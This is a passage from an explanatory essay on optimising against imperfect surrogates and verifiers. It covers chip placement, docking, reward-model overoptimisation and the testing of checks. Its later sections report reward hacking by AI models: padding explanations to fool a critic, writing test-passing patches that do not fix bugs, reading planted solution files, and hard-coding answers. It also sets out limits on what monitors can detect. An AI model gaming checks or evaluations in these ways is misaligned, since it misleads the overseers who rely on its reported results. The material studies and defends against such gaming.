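Ma and Zhao fitted many surrogates, which are learned models that predict the result of full evaluation, on three problems where they knew every true answer. Two were sets of settings for training machine-learning models, with 1,152 and 576 options, and the third was a set of 15,625 small neural-network designs. Two linear surrogates fitted with the same procedure gave predictions that were too optimistic for 24.7% and 25.2% of randomly drawn options. When Ma and Zhao used each surrogate to select the option with the best predicted result from pools of 1,000, one surrogate's prediction for the selected option was never too optimistic and the other's always was. The ordinary accuracy figures did not reveal this difference, and only evaluating the selected options did.

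Across 432 fits, R² predicted moderately well how much was lost by using a surrogate to choose designs on the two smaller problems, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. It predicted this less well on the neural-network designs, where the correlation was between 0.33 and 0.38.

Statistical safety limits have the same weakness if they hold only for designs on average. In the warehouse example, adding 0.84 million to every estimate gives a ceiling that 80% of designs stay under, but the champion stays under its ceiling only about 3% of the time. Ma and Zhao found a similar problem with conformal prediction. They set a limit that should fail for 20% of candidates, and it worked as intended on random candidates but failed for up to 99% of champions.

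### Chip placement

Chip design offers the best public evidence of what happens when people optimise hard against a quick estimate. A chip's macros are its large blocks, such as memories, and their positions affect nearly everything later in the design. To evaluate a layout fully, engineers run software that places the small components and routes every wire, and then measure wire length, power and timing. The two usual timing measures are worst negative slack, which is how late the latest signal arrives, and total negative slack, which is the combined lateness of all the late signals.

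In 2021, Google researchers published a method in *Nature* that trains an AI agent to place macros. Full evaluation is too slow to run after every attempt, so the agent receives a "proxy cost" that combines estimated wire length, density and congestion. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tested how well this cost predicts the final result in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, revised 2025). They ran 30 layouts of one processor, all with a low proxy cost (below 1.0), through a commercial tool.

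They report Kendall correlations, which compare the layouts two at a time. A value of 1 means the layout with the lower proxy cost is always better, and 0 means it is better half the time.

| Final result | Kendall correlation with proxy cost | Pairs that the proxy cost ranks correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Wire length | 0.40 | 70% |
| Power | 0.32 | 66% |
| Total lateness | 0.09 | 55% |
| Worst lateness | 0.05 | 53% |

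The proxy cost therefore predicted timing hardly better than chance. The sample is small, though. With 30 layouts, a correlation has to exceed about 0.25 to be distinguishable from chance, so the true correlation with timing could be anywhere from zero to modest. Other figures from Cheng and colleagues suggest a stronger link. They ran the same training method nine times on the same processor to see how much the results vary. In 31 of the 36 possible pairs, the layout with the lower proxy cost also had less total lateness, which gives a correlation of 0.72. The two results are hard to reconcile, and both samples are too small to settle the question.

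Larger differences in proxy cost can mislead too. On one version of BlackParrot, a larger processor, the layout from AlphaChip (Google's current name for its method) had a proxy cost 23% lower than a human expert's. After routing, the expert's layout had 22% less wire than AlphaChip's and less than a quarter of the total lateness.

### The dispute with the Google authors

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied to an earlier version of this assessment, a conference paper from 2023. Goldie and Mirhoseini led the work on the original method. They argue that the critics never ran it as published. The updated assessment changed most of what they objected to:

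| Objection to the 2023 paper | Updated assessment |
|---|---|
| No pre-training on other chips | Uses Google's published pre-trained model, and some of the critics' own |
| 26 processes collecting training data instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors instead of 16 | 256 processes, still 8 graphics processors |
| Training stopped too early | Up to 400 rounds, twice the suggested number |
| Outdated chip technology (45 and 12 nanometres) | Adds 7-nanometre test cases |
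| Correlations only for proxy costs below 0.9, on one 45-nanometre chip | Correlations for proxy costs below 1.0, on one 7-nanometre chip |

Cheng and colleagues cite the Google team's earlier publications to argue that more data-collecting processes would have made training faster but not better. They found that simulated annealing, a much older search method, reached a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip in six of nine test cases while using far less computing. But AlphaChip had less total lateness in most of the nine, so which method ranks higher depends on whether they are compared by proxy cost or by timing.

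Google's best evidence for AlphaChip is internal. In a blind study in 2020, engineers ranked layouts of 20 blocks from Google's AI chips by their final measurements. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. Google has since used AlphaChip's layouts in three generations of those chips. Outsiders can't check the comparison because the vendors' licences forbid publishing it. Cheng and colleagues knew of no published independent reproduction as of November 2025, and note that some of the data and code were still unavailable. *Nature* investigated the original paper and, according to Goldie and colleagues, found in its favour. But one of the paper's reviewers withdrew a commentary that had praised it, as DatacenterDynamics reported in *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*.

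The two sides disagree much less about the proxy cost than about the method. Goldie and colleagues describe the correlations in the 2023 paper as weak but positive for everything except chip area, which their method doesn't try to reduce. They add that machine learning often works with weak proxies, and that a different team found that similar costs correlate with final results.

The complaint about the cut-off at 0.9 is partly right. Looking only at good layouts lowers the correlation, and a proxy that can't rank good layouts may still be excellent at rejecting bad ones. But a supervisor picking the best layout is choosing among good ones, so the low correlation is the one that matters for that decision. The blind study is consistent with this, since a weak proxy guided the search and engineers judged the results by final measurements.

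### Estimating at a later stage

Other placement methods had the same problem. In *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested six of them on 20 circuits and ran the results through the full design process in OpenROAD, a free set of chip-design tools. Most of the six tried to minimise an early estimate of wire length. The one with the worst estimate, 68% above that of OpenROAD's own placer, had the best timing of the six. On a single processor they examined closely, a method called AutoDMP had the lowest wire estimate and the shortest final wires but by far the worst timing, partly because later steps added fewer components to speed up slow signals. None of the six matched OpenROAD's own placer on worst lateness.

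In *PPAPlace*, Chen and Han (2026) studied how late in the design process an estimate must be made to rank layouts correctly. For each of ten circuits, they recorded the timing of 20 layouts at every stage.

| Estimate | Average rank correlation with final worst lateness | Range across circuits | Hours per layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire length after placement | −0.03 | −0.21 to 0.14 | under 0.01 |
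| Timing before the clock network exists | 0.05 | −0.14 to 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Timing with the clock network | 0.38 | −0.31 to 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Timing after approximate routing | 0.86 | 0.78 to 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Full evaluation | 1 | | 3.7 |

Twelve minutes of computing per layout gave most of the benefit that nearly four hours would have. The improvement is abrupt, and an eight-minute estimate is still negatively related to the final result on some circuits, so a supervisor can't assume that estimates improve steadily with computing time.

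Chen and Han then trained a surrogate on 5,000 layouts with timing from the approximate-routing stage, and used it to steer placement on five other circuits. Collecting the training data took about 63 hours. After full routing, worst lateness was on average 22% lower than with OpenROAD's placer, and total lateness was 51% lower. Three of the five circuits have close relatives among the training circuits. The gains on the other two were 15% and 38%.

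The 0.86 was measured on layouts that had not been optimised against the estimate, and it might be lower for layouts that had. The gains after full routing suggest that it stays high enough to be useful. For the warehouse, the equivalent would be to price a list of materials and labour for each layout instead of multiplying its floor area by a standard rate.

### Docking scores

Drug designers often choose molecules by docking score. A docking program fits a molecule into a pocket on a protein and estimates how tightly the two would bind. Many scoring formulas add up favourable contacts between atoms, so large, greasy molecules tend to score well whether or not they bind well. A generator that optimises only the score will tend to add atoms. Chemists sometimes divide the score by the number of atoms, but this favours very small molecules.

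Docking is slow enough that teams train surrogates to predict its results. Ma and Zhao list a docking campaign alongside laboratory work as an expensive evaluation that a surrogate can replace. A team could measure such a surrogate's errors carefully, correct for the optimizer's curse and still choose a poor drug, because both steps assume the docking score is correct. Separate control models can expose some of these errors in the docking score, but only a laboratory test can show whether the molecule binds.

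Ma and Zhao describe a similar case with crystals. One project screened millions of candidates by predicted stability, and researchers using an automated laboratory guided by the rankings reported dozens of new compounds. Independent experts re-examined the evidence and concluded that most of these were misidentified or already known.

### Searching with a surrogate and old records

If the warehouse company trains a surrogate on past projects and then searches for a better design without evaluating any new ones, it is doing offline model-based optimisation. The company wants a design better than any in its records, but the surrogate has no data on such designs. Ma and Zhao imitated this situation by training surrogates only on the worse half of the options. The option chosen with one surrogate had a predicted score of 0.43 but an actual score of 0.34. That gap was 22% of the range of scores,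 and the best option beat the chosen one by 38% of the range.

One remedy is to make the surrogate conservative, so that it predicts, say, a cost that four out of five designs would stay under. This can change the choice only if the added margin varies between designs, because adding the same margin to every estimate doesn't change their order. Conservative training probably helps, but it doesn't guarantee conservative predictions. Ma and Zhao trained surrogates this way. On one problem, two of them made overoptimistic predictions for at most 2.7% and 8.1% of their champions. On another, two fits used the same recipe, and one performed well while the other made overoptimistic predictions for 30% of its champions in pools of 100.

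Averaging several estimators reduces the errors they don't share. Using three estimators with independent errors would lower the expected cost of the chosen warehouse from 7.7 million to 7.2 million. If half of each estimator's error variance were common to all three, the expected cost would fall only to 7.5 million. Disagreement between estimators is a useful warning sign, but it won't reveal an error they all make, such as leaving out the roof.

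Staying near known designs limits how wrong a surrogate can be, and some surrogates are built to keep their predictions within the range of the data. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, or a nearest-neighbour model, which averages the most similar past cases, can never predict a cost below the lowest it has on record. In Ma and Zhao's experiments, such models were too optimistic about as many as a third of random options, but almost never about the top-ranked options in large pools. Only the linear surrogates, which extend trends beyond the data, could fail every time. Since a nearest-neighbour model did as well as a forest, the protection seems to come more from keeping predictions within the range of the data than from averaging many trees.

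The drawback is that these models can't recognise a design that beats everything in the records. Chen and Han let their search move further and could see where it went wrong. On one circuit, adjusting the layout in the direction the surrogate indicated improved the true timing for about 20 steps, but after step 22 it got worse because the layout had left the range of the training data. The damage was small, and they settled on 30 steps after comparing true results on that circuit. A supervisor who saw only the surrogate's predictions could not have chosen that number on any sound basis.

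Another approach is to train the surrogate to rank designs correctly instead of predicting their exact costs. Ma and Zhao prove that this is the right target, because a surrogate's choice is within a given tolerance of the best design in every possible pool if and only if it never reverses two designs whose true values differ by more than that tolerance. Chen and Han penalise their surrogate for each pair of layouts it ranks in the wrong order. They kept the penalty in all their comparisons, so it's unclear how much it contributed.

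The surrogate ranked layouts by timing clearly better when it learned from later-stage estimates. With the same network, its Kendall correlation with timing was 0.13 when it trained on early timing estimates and 0.31 when it trained on estimates made after approximate routing. Training on full evaluations raised the correlation only to 0.34 and took 18 times the resources per layout. Ranking well against a poor estimate is of little use, and so is being conservative about one, so switching to a later-stage estimate looks like the best first improvement to make.

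The company can also spend its money on contractors' bids for a shortlist of designs. The figures below assume that estimation errors are normally distributed and that a contractor's bid reveals the true cost.

| Method of choosing among 1,000 designs | Expected true cost (millions) |
|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | 7.7 |
| Lowest average of three estimates that share half their error variance | 7.5 |
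| Lowest average of three independent estimates | 7.2 |
| Lowest estimate from a method with half the error | 7.1 |
| Bids for the five lowest original estimates, then the cheapest bid | 7.1 |
| Perfect knowledge of every cost | 6.8 |

Getting contractors' bids on five designs helps as much here as halving the error in the cost estimates for all 1,000. It also protects against the missing roof, because the contractors would include the roof in their price and the company would then choose one of the other four designs.

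## Testing the critics before the search starts

Contractors' bids come late, when the search has already shaped every candidate. The company can find many faults earlier by running its critics on designs whose true quality it already knows. Veit's two test cases per check are a start, and for the evacuation check the company might extend them to four kinds of layout:

| Kind | Example | What a wrong verdict reveals |
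|---|---|---|
| Good | A hall that emptied in 120 seconds in real drills | The check rejects sound designs |
| Subtly broken | The same hall, with half the staff leaving through the roller door | The simulator treats a shut door as open |
| Padded | A slow hall with twelve extra exits into a fenced yard | The check counts exits and doesn't follow people to safety |
| Degenerate | A hall with nobody in it | The check passes a design when it has nothing to measure |

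Selection error is the probability that a critic ranks the worse of two designs higher, with a tie counting as half an error. For a pass/fail check with false-accept rate *a* and false-reject rate *r*, the selection error on a pair with one good and one flawed design is (*a* + *r*)/2. A check that accepts 20% of flawed designs and rejects no good ones has a selection error of 10% on such a pair.

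A check that passes every design and a check that fails every design both have a selection error of 50%, the same as a coin toss, but they err in opposite directions. The first is optimistic, because its errors make designs look better than they are, and the second is pessimistic.

### Seven degraded critics

Researchers can rarely tell what such figures mean for a search, because they don't know the true quality of each design the generator produces. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a case where a program can compute that quality exactly. They used access-control policies, which allow or block an action such as an AI agent sending an e-mail. Each decision depends on ten features, including the user's role and whether the message contains passwords, which have 124,416 possible combinations. Their program checked them all and found, for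 each decision, the smallest sets of features that settle it regardless of the other features.

The generator was a language model with 4 billion parameters, and each "design" was a short explanation of one decision. Precision *P* is the share of the cited features that matter, and recall *R* is the share of a smallest sufficient set that the explanation cites. The true quality is

2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

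minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

They then made seven imperfect critics and tested them on prepared explanations. Some were complete, and others gave half the reason, cited every feature, gave no reason, stated the wrong decision or cited only irrelevant features. Finally, they trained the model for 150 steps against each critic and recorded the true quality throughout. The true quality started at 0.731 on 96 decisions from policies outside the training set.

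| Critic | Its defect | Selection error | Average error | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (for comparison) | None | 0 | None | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | Ignores the reasons | 0.504 | Optimistic | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Asks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.208 | Optimistic | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Asks only how much of the reason the explanation cites | 0.132 | Optimistic | 0.692 |
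| Noise | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | Pessimistic | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.030 | Slightly optimistic | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Stale policy | Lacks one of the policy's rules | 0.023 to 0.042 | Pessimistic | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Reads the explanation with a model instead of fixed rules | 0.090 | Pessimistic | 0.865 |

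Where the last column has two values, each comes from a separate training run. The directions of error and the judge's selection error come from a second test, on policies similar to those used in training.

### Padding, saturation, dilution and no harm

Extra features never lower the sufficiency critic's score, so the model learned to cite more of them. By the end of the first run, the critic's score was 0.940, while true quality had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One late explanation cited eight features, only three of which mattered. Its recall was 1 and its precision 0.375, which gives a true quality of 0.55, but it got the critic's maximum score. The recall-only critic doesn't penalise extra features either, and its final score was 0.974 when true quality was 0.692. The explanations became shorter in all three runs, so a length limit would not have stopped the model from adding irrelevant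 features.

The outcome-only critic failed because its scores saturated. The training method compares eight attempts at the same decision and learns from differences in their scores. Nearly every attempt stated the right decision, so all eight scored the same at 137 of the 150 steps, and the model learned nothing from those steps.

Noise weakened the training signal. True quality still reached 0.821 with 5% of features misread, but it fell to 0.678 at 15% and 0.641 at 30%.

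The other three critics did little or no harm, because they still ranked explanations in nearly the right order. The stale-policy critic's scores were more than 0.3 too low by the end of training, yet the model learned about as well as with the exact critic. One run with coarse categories fell 0.065 short of the average with the exact critic, slightly more than the 0.05 limit Arunkumar and colleagues had set for "harmless".

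They recommend pessimistic critics where some error is unavoidable. In their analysis, optimistic critics did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones for a given selection error, after weighting by the share of training steps that taught the model anything. Without that weighting, the difference mostly disappears. On the training policies, the sufficiency critic and 15% noise had similar selection errors (0.21 and 0.19), and both lowered true quality by about 0.2. A better argument for pessimism is that the supervisor can see the problem. Results looked poor under the noisy critic, which would prompt an investigation, but near-perfect under the sufficiency critic.

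Whether a critic scores too high or too low also depends on the test designs. The judge scored the prepared explanations slightly too low on average, but it gave the model's own first answers 0.884 when their true quality was 0.731. A supervisor should therefore include some of the generator's output among the test designs.

### What replicated

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the training with different software, two models and eight configurations. The sufficiency critic reduced true quality in all ten runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven of them. Optimistic critics again did more damage for a given selection error, but the ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 10.5.

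The size of the damage did not replicate. It averaged 0.218 in the original runs and ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. None of the explanations tested, including the number of trainable parameters and the numerical precision, accounted for the gap. The starting model did matter in one comparison. When Phi-3.5-mini started at 0.764 instead of 0.672, the damage rose from 0.017 to 0.087. A critic that seems safe with a weak generator may therefore be unsafe with a better one.

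These results all come from small models that write a few sentences about one kind of decision. A model with 8 billion parameters did not fit on the hardware. The team also adapted 14 real policies. The outcome-only critic again did no better than chance on these, but the task was too easy for training to reveal any damage.

The padding habit did carry over to five of those policies that the model had never seen. The model's explanations still had the highest average quality score of the six models compared, although the differences were within the margin of error. These policies have only three to ten features, so citing nearly all of them lowers precision only slightly. Even an exactly calculated score can therefore be high despite a flaw, if the formula barely penalises that flaw.

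### Attacking one's own checks

Prepared designs contain only the faults that somebody thought of. To find others, a supervisor can have people or AI systems try to pass the checks without doing the work. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) did this in *Multi-step SWE* for a benchmark of 69 long programming tasks. One task was to speed up a cryptographic library. A submission that stored its answers and returned them for repeated inputs made one function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the legitimate reference solution. In another task, a background process overwrote the file that held the score.

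Each successful attack led to a new check. To counter the attack that used stored answers, the evaluator now changes the inputs on every timed call. Zeng and colleagues then ran each new check on both the attack that prompted it and the reference solution.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) shows why it matters to run the checks on a reference solution known to be correct. A language model wrote 111 tests meant to block known exploits. Of the 105 that gave a clear result on the correct solution, 65 rejected it. Asking a second model whether the tests worked did not help much. Across four versions of the procedure, this judge said that a test blocked its exploit in 61 cases that could be checked by running the test, and it was wrong in 30 of them. In one version, it reported that seven of eight tasks had been repaired, when only one had.

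In the main study, Rajan attacked SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark where AI agents repair real bugs in open-source software and a test suite decides whether each repair counts. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. An early version of the study reported that 14 of 49 tasks (28.6%) accepted such a patch, and Arunkumar and colleagues cite roughly that figure. But on three of those tasks, the only supposed exploits that passed were the developers' own fix, so the corrected rate is 11 of 49 (22.4%).

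Even the corrected rate depends heavily on the attacker and on the definition of a wrong patch:

| Attacker | Tasks that accept a patch unlike the correct fix | Tasks where it also differs on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |

The second column is the safer measure of wrong patches, because a patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be a valid repair. Together, the three runs with the stronger attacker broke 35 of the 49 tasks, more than any single run did. A supervisor should use the strongest attacker available, run it several times and confirm each apparent exploit. In the warehouse case, a layout designed to fool the evacuation check counts as a false pass only after the fire engineers have found it unsafe.

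Checks can still accept wrong answers after they have been repaired. Engineers had spent 404 hours repairing a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro V2, before Rajan attacked it, and 23 of 100 sampled tasks still accepted a wrong patch. One of these patches was supposed to rewrite queries but was just a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

### Altering known-good designs

A supervisor can also test a critic by changing a correct design in ways whose effect is clear. Froger and colleagues tested their critic for phone assistants this way, altering correct sequences of actions so that some stayed valid and others became wrong, then comparing the critic's verdicts with the right ones. They warn that such tests "only catch anticipated behaviors" and that the altered sequences may not resemble anything an agent would do, so they also used the hand-labelled attempts.

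The tests need repeating whenever the critic changes. When Froger and colleagues replaced the model inside their critic with either of two others, the critic accepted 89% of correct attempts, down from 95%.

Rajan applied the same idea to programs that grade scientific results. A script made 780 altered versions of correct results by scaling numbers, adding noise, shuffling rows or deleting values, then ran them through the graders for 40 tasks. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks when the locations of the best values were missing. Rajan's AI attackers had not got past any of these five. Attackers look for shortcuts that a generator might take, while alterations also expose loose tolerances and unchecked fields.

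*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes a related method that runs a faulty check and a strict version side by side and logs the results. The faults include accepting the first number in a response as the answer.

### Sampling the generator's ordinary mistakes

Checks can also accept mistakes that weren't designed to fool them. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured this on short Python problems with about three original tests each and about a hundred extra tests from another project. Before training the model, Zhang drew 16 answers from it for each problem. A problem's leakiness is the share of answers that fail the extra tests, out of those that pass the original ones.

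Leakiness predicted where false passes would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On problems with some measured leakiness, 45.9% of the rewarded answers were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

However, the damage was small. After 400 steps, the model trained on the original tests solved 0.2 percentage points fewer new problems than one trained on the extra tests, and the 95% upper limit on the gap was 0.75 points. The share of false passes didn't grow during training, and untrained models already made the same mistakes. A likely reason the padding experiment turned out differently is that padding reliably raised the score, whereas here a wrong program never scored higher than a correct one. The models were also small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

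The extra tests were also imperfect. Zhang examined all 2,821 false passes from the main model and could confirm that the code was wrong in only 48% of them. Many of the others failed because of faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. A company that tests its critics against an old engineering report should also check the report for errors.

### Separating the author of the checks from the generator

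If the same AI system produces a design and writes the check for it, the check may test how the system built the design rather than whether it works. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *CUA-Gym* when building training tasks for agents that operate computers, so they split the work between two AI agents. One prepares the computer's starting state and an example of the finished task. The other writes the check from the task description, and can query both states but can't read the first agent's scripts or files.

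The system accepts a task only if both of the first agent's scripts run, the finished state scores 1, the starting state scores 0, and the check contains no forbidden shortcut, such as giving points just because a file exists. If any condition isn't met, the agents try again, up to five rounds in total.

Testing a check on only two states can miss serious faults. A check that awards full marks to any hall with doors would still pass, because it would give an empty plot 0 and a finished warehouse 1. Wang and colleagues therefore added a vote by several language models, which removed about 3,100 tasks, and trial runs by a capable agent, which removed another 1,278. They acknowledge that checks can still be too loose. Their evidence for the separation is also indirect, mainly that training on the resulting tasks was stable.

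Whoever writes the warehouse's evacuation check should work from the fire regulations and the company's requirements, without seeing how the generator lays out exits.

### Planting shortcuts for the generator

Testing the critics shows which flaws they miss, but not whether the generator will exploit those flaws. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) planted an easy shortcut in 89 programming tasks by putting a folder with the solution and the tests in each agent's workspace. A monitor recorded any access to the folder.

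GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of tasks when given no warning, in 15.9% when given a general warning to avoid unintended solutions, and in none when told not to open solution or test files. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them in 47.7% of tasks without a warning, in 59.8% with the general warning, and in 16.3% when told not to read that folder. The figures without a warning may overstate misconduct, because the note in the folder explained what the files were for and didn't forbid reading them. Claude Opus 5 openly mentioned in one report that it had used them.

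The monitor flags only real accesses, but it can't detect any other shortcut, so Roth and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. The rates are also a poor guide to other kinds of cheating. On a different benchmark, where agents can pass only by exploiting tests that contradict the instructions, four of the same models did so in 78% to 100% of tasks, but on a third benchmark none of the four cheated in more than 2%. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three models, yet it exploited the contradictory tests least often.

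### How many planted faults are enough

Suppose the company plants *n* independent faults and the check catches all of them. The 95% upper bound on the share of such faults that the check accepts is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Faults planted, none accepted | 95% upper bound on the false-accept rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single false pass among the 300 would raise the bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%. Small samples can mislead badly. On three of Zhang's problems, the test before training found no false passes among one, four and one passing answers respectively, yet more than half of the answers rewarded in training were false passes.

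Even at a rate of 1%, about nine of 900 flawed layouts would get through, and the cheapest of them might win.

The bound holds only for faults like the ones planted. If the 300 consist of ten kinds with 30 examples each, the bound for any one kind is 9.5%. If they are all versions of the roller-door layout, the bound applies only to that layout, and the company still doesn't know how often the critics would miss blocked stairs.

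Suppose 80% of the generator's flawed layouts have faults of the kinds planted in the test, and the check catches all of these but misses all of the other 20%. The test then finds no false passes among 300 planted faults, while the check accepts one in five of the generator's flawed layouts. A search that keeps what passes will produce more layouts with the kinds of fault nobody planted. Planting 3,000 faults of the same kinds as before would lower the calculated bound to 0.1% without catching any more of the generator's flawed layouts.

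## Deciding how hard to search against the verdicts

However well the company tests its checks, some flawed layouts will still pass, and how much they matter depends on how the company searches for layouts. As before, *p* is the pass rate and *q* is the share of passes that are false. If training on past verdicts raises *p* from 0.50 to 0.70 and *q* from 0.10 to 0.40, the proportion of sound layouts falls from 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45 to 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42. The company sees only the pass rate, which rises by 20 percentage points.

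### What makes the false share grow

Moya and colleagues trace the growth of *q* to two forces. They sort designs into sound ones, false passes and failures. For each group, let *s* be the direction in which a small change to the generator's parameters raises that group's probability fastest in relative terms. During training, the logarithm of the odds *q*/(1 − *q*) then grows at the rate

*p*(1 − *p*) × [(*s*_false − *s*_sound)·(*s*_sound − *s*_fail) + *q* |*s*_false − *s*_sound|²].

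The first term in the square brackets, "leakage", is positive if the changes that turn failures into sound designs also favour false passes over sound designs. For example, the generator may learn to put exits on the nearest wall. Doing so also produces false passes if that wall usually holds the roller doors, but the term can be negative if it usually holds ordinary doors.

The second term, "hack bias", produces the feedback loop described earlier, in which false passes influence the generator more strongly as the false share grows. This term is never negative. If leakage is −0.2 and the squared length is 1, a false share of 15% shrinks and a false share of 25% grows. The threshold between shrinking and growing moves as the generator changes, so a share that is shrinking now may grow later.

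In simulations that started with a false share of 10%, correctness rose along with the pass rate. When the share started at 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and when the share started at 50%, correctness fell throughout. Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a check that covered only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After 20 rounds, 99.4% of the answers passed and 2.2% were correct. Copying a hint is an unusually easy shortcut, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about other tasks.

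Training against the checks doesn't have to increase the share of passes that are false. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from the known result that, when training penalises moving away from the original generator, the ideal solution makes every passing answer to a given problem more likely by the same factor. If sound answers to that problem outnumbered false passes ten to one before training, they still do afterwards. The overall false share can still rise, because hard problems, where false passes are more common, come to supply more of the passes.

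Real training departs from this ideal because it uses one set of parameters for every problem. Li and colleagues trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, with a check that accepted one wrong answer to each. At the start, about 13% of the passes were false. When every problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training cut that to 2.5%, since each wrong answer earned a reward on one problem and a penalty on the others. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share of false passes ended at 16% on average, and five of the ten runs ended above the starting level. With training steps three times as large, the share ended 60 percentage points above the starting level.

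This may explain why the false share stayed flat in Zhang's experiment, where the leaks differed from problem to problem, but Li and colleagues offer it only as a hypothesis. For the warehouse company, the hypothesis suggests first fixing any flaw that the generator repeats from site to site. In the multiplication task, two repairs removed the same number of errors from the check but led to final accuracies up to 38 points apart.

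### Three limits of verdict feedback

Moya and colleagues prove that, in general, the company could not detect the growth of *q* by studying its training records more closely. This holds even if the records include every design, every verdict and every state of the generator.

Suppose people leave through a roller door in 60% of the passing layouts and through a side door in the rest. Consider three possible worlds. In world A, both plans are safe. In world B, the roller-door plan is unsafe, and in world C, the side-door plan is unsafe.

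The check passes both plans in world A and in world B. With the same random draws, the generator receives the same verdicts, changes in the same way and produces the same next layouts. Because the two records are identical, a monitor that raises the alarm in B raises it just as often in A, where nothing is wrong.

Knowing that some passes are false isn't enough to identify them. Worlds B and C both contain false passes and produce the same record, so a monitor gives the same answer about any layout in both. That answer is right in one world and wrong in the other, so the monitor errs at least half the time in at least one of them.

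The company might still hope to adjust the training so that false passes become rarer but sound designs do not. In world B, that requires fewer roller-door layouts without reducing the number of side-door ones. In world C, it requires the reverse. An adjustment based only on the record would be the same in both worlds, so it can't work in both.

The proofs assume a fixed critic that never fails a sound design and a supervisor with no other knowledge of correctness. Allowing false fails doesn't help the supervisor, because it only adds possible worlds. The assumption about knowledge matters much more, because anyone who knows that the roller door stays shut in winter can rule out worlds A and C.

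Reading the designs helps only with such knowledge, because the record in the proofs already contains every design in full. A supervisor who reads just the list of doors, and knows which ones open, can reject every roller-door layout. The same argument applies to whatever the list leaves out, such as a rack that blocks the route to an exit. The limits are therefore mostly about flaws that nobody knows to look for. They are also limits on what can be guaranteed, so a monitor may still do well on a particular task.

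Even without a known correct answer, knowing which changes shouldn't affect a result can be enough to expose an error. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that picks out the eastbound ones. Some models just listed the eastbound trains by name, which passed a check that only tried the rule on those trains. When the researchers renamed the trains and ran the check again, the lists failed but real rules still passed. The warehouse company could similarly mirror a layout from left to right and simulate it again. If the evacuation time changes by more than the usual variation between runs, the simulator is responding to something other than the building.

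### How damage grows with search

Early work on this question measured search by how far it moves a generator from its starting point. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *K*, which is zero if every design stays as probable as before. Picking the best of *N* candidates gives *K* = ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, or about 1.4 for 10 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model as the truth and optimised against others that had learned to imitate it. The true score first rose and then fell. For training by reinforcement learning, the curve was

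true gain = *d*(α − β ln *d*), where *d* = √*K*

and α and β depend on the critic's size and training data. The gain peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). If the formula holds that far out, the whole gain is gone at 2.7 times that distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

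The 2022 work could not say clearly how the peak depends on the critic's training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained critics on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used each to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The best achievable gain grew roughly as

√min(ln *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons. Searching beyond what the data supports adds nothing and may do harm. By their bounds, ten times as much data justifies somewhere between three and ten times as many candidates. The returns are small, however. If the gain is proportional to √ln *M*, then 500 times as many comparisons raise it by only 40%. They also located each peak with the true scores, which the company doesn't have.

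*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied a pass/fail case in which models write programs until one passes its tests. However many attempts a model makes, its accuracy cannot exceed the share of its passing programs that are correct. Weaker models had a lower share, so some of them could not match a single attempt by a stronger model even with unlimited attempts. The company may therefore gain more from a better generator than from a longer search.

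Recent work has found search pressure that a count of candidates would miss, both in longer reasoning and in training. In Helff and colleagues' train puzzles, the models produced one answer each but could reason for longer before giving it. GPT-5-mini took the shortcut 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84 times at high. Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of another model, one rewarded by the weak check and the other by the renaming check. A gap between passing and truly solving the task opened midway through training with the weak check and kept widening, but it stayed near zero with the renaming check.

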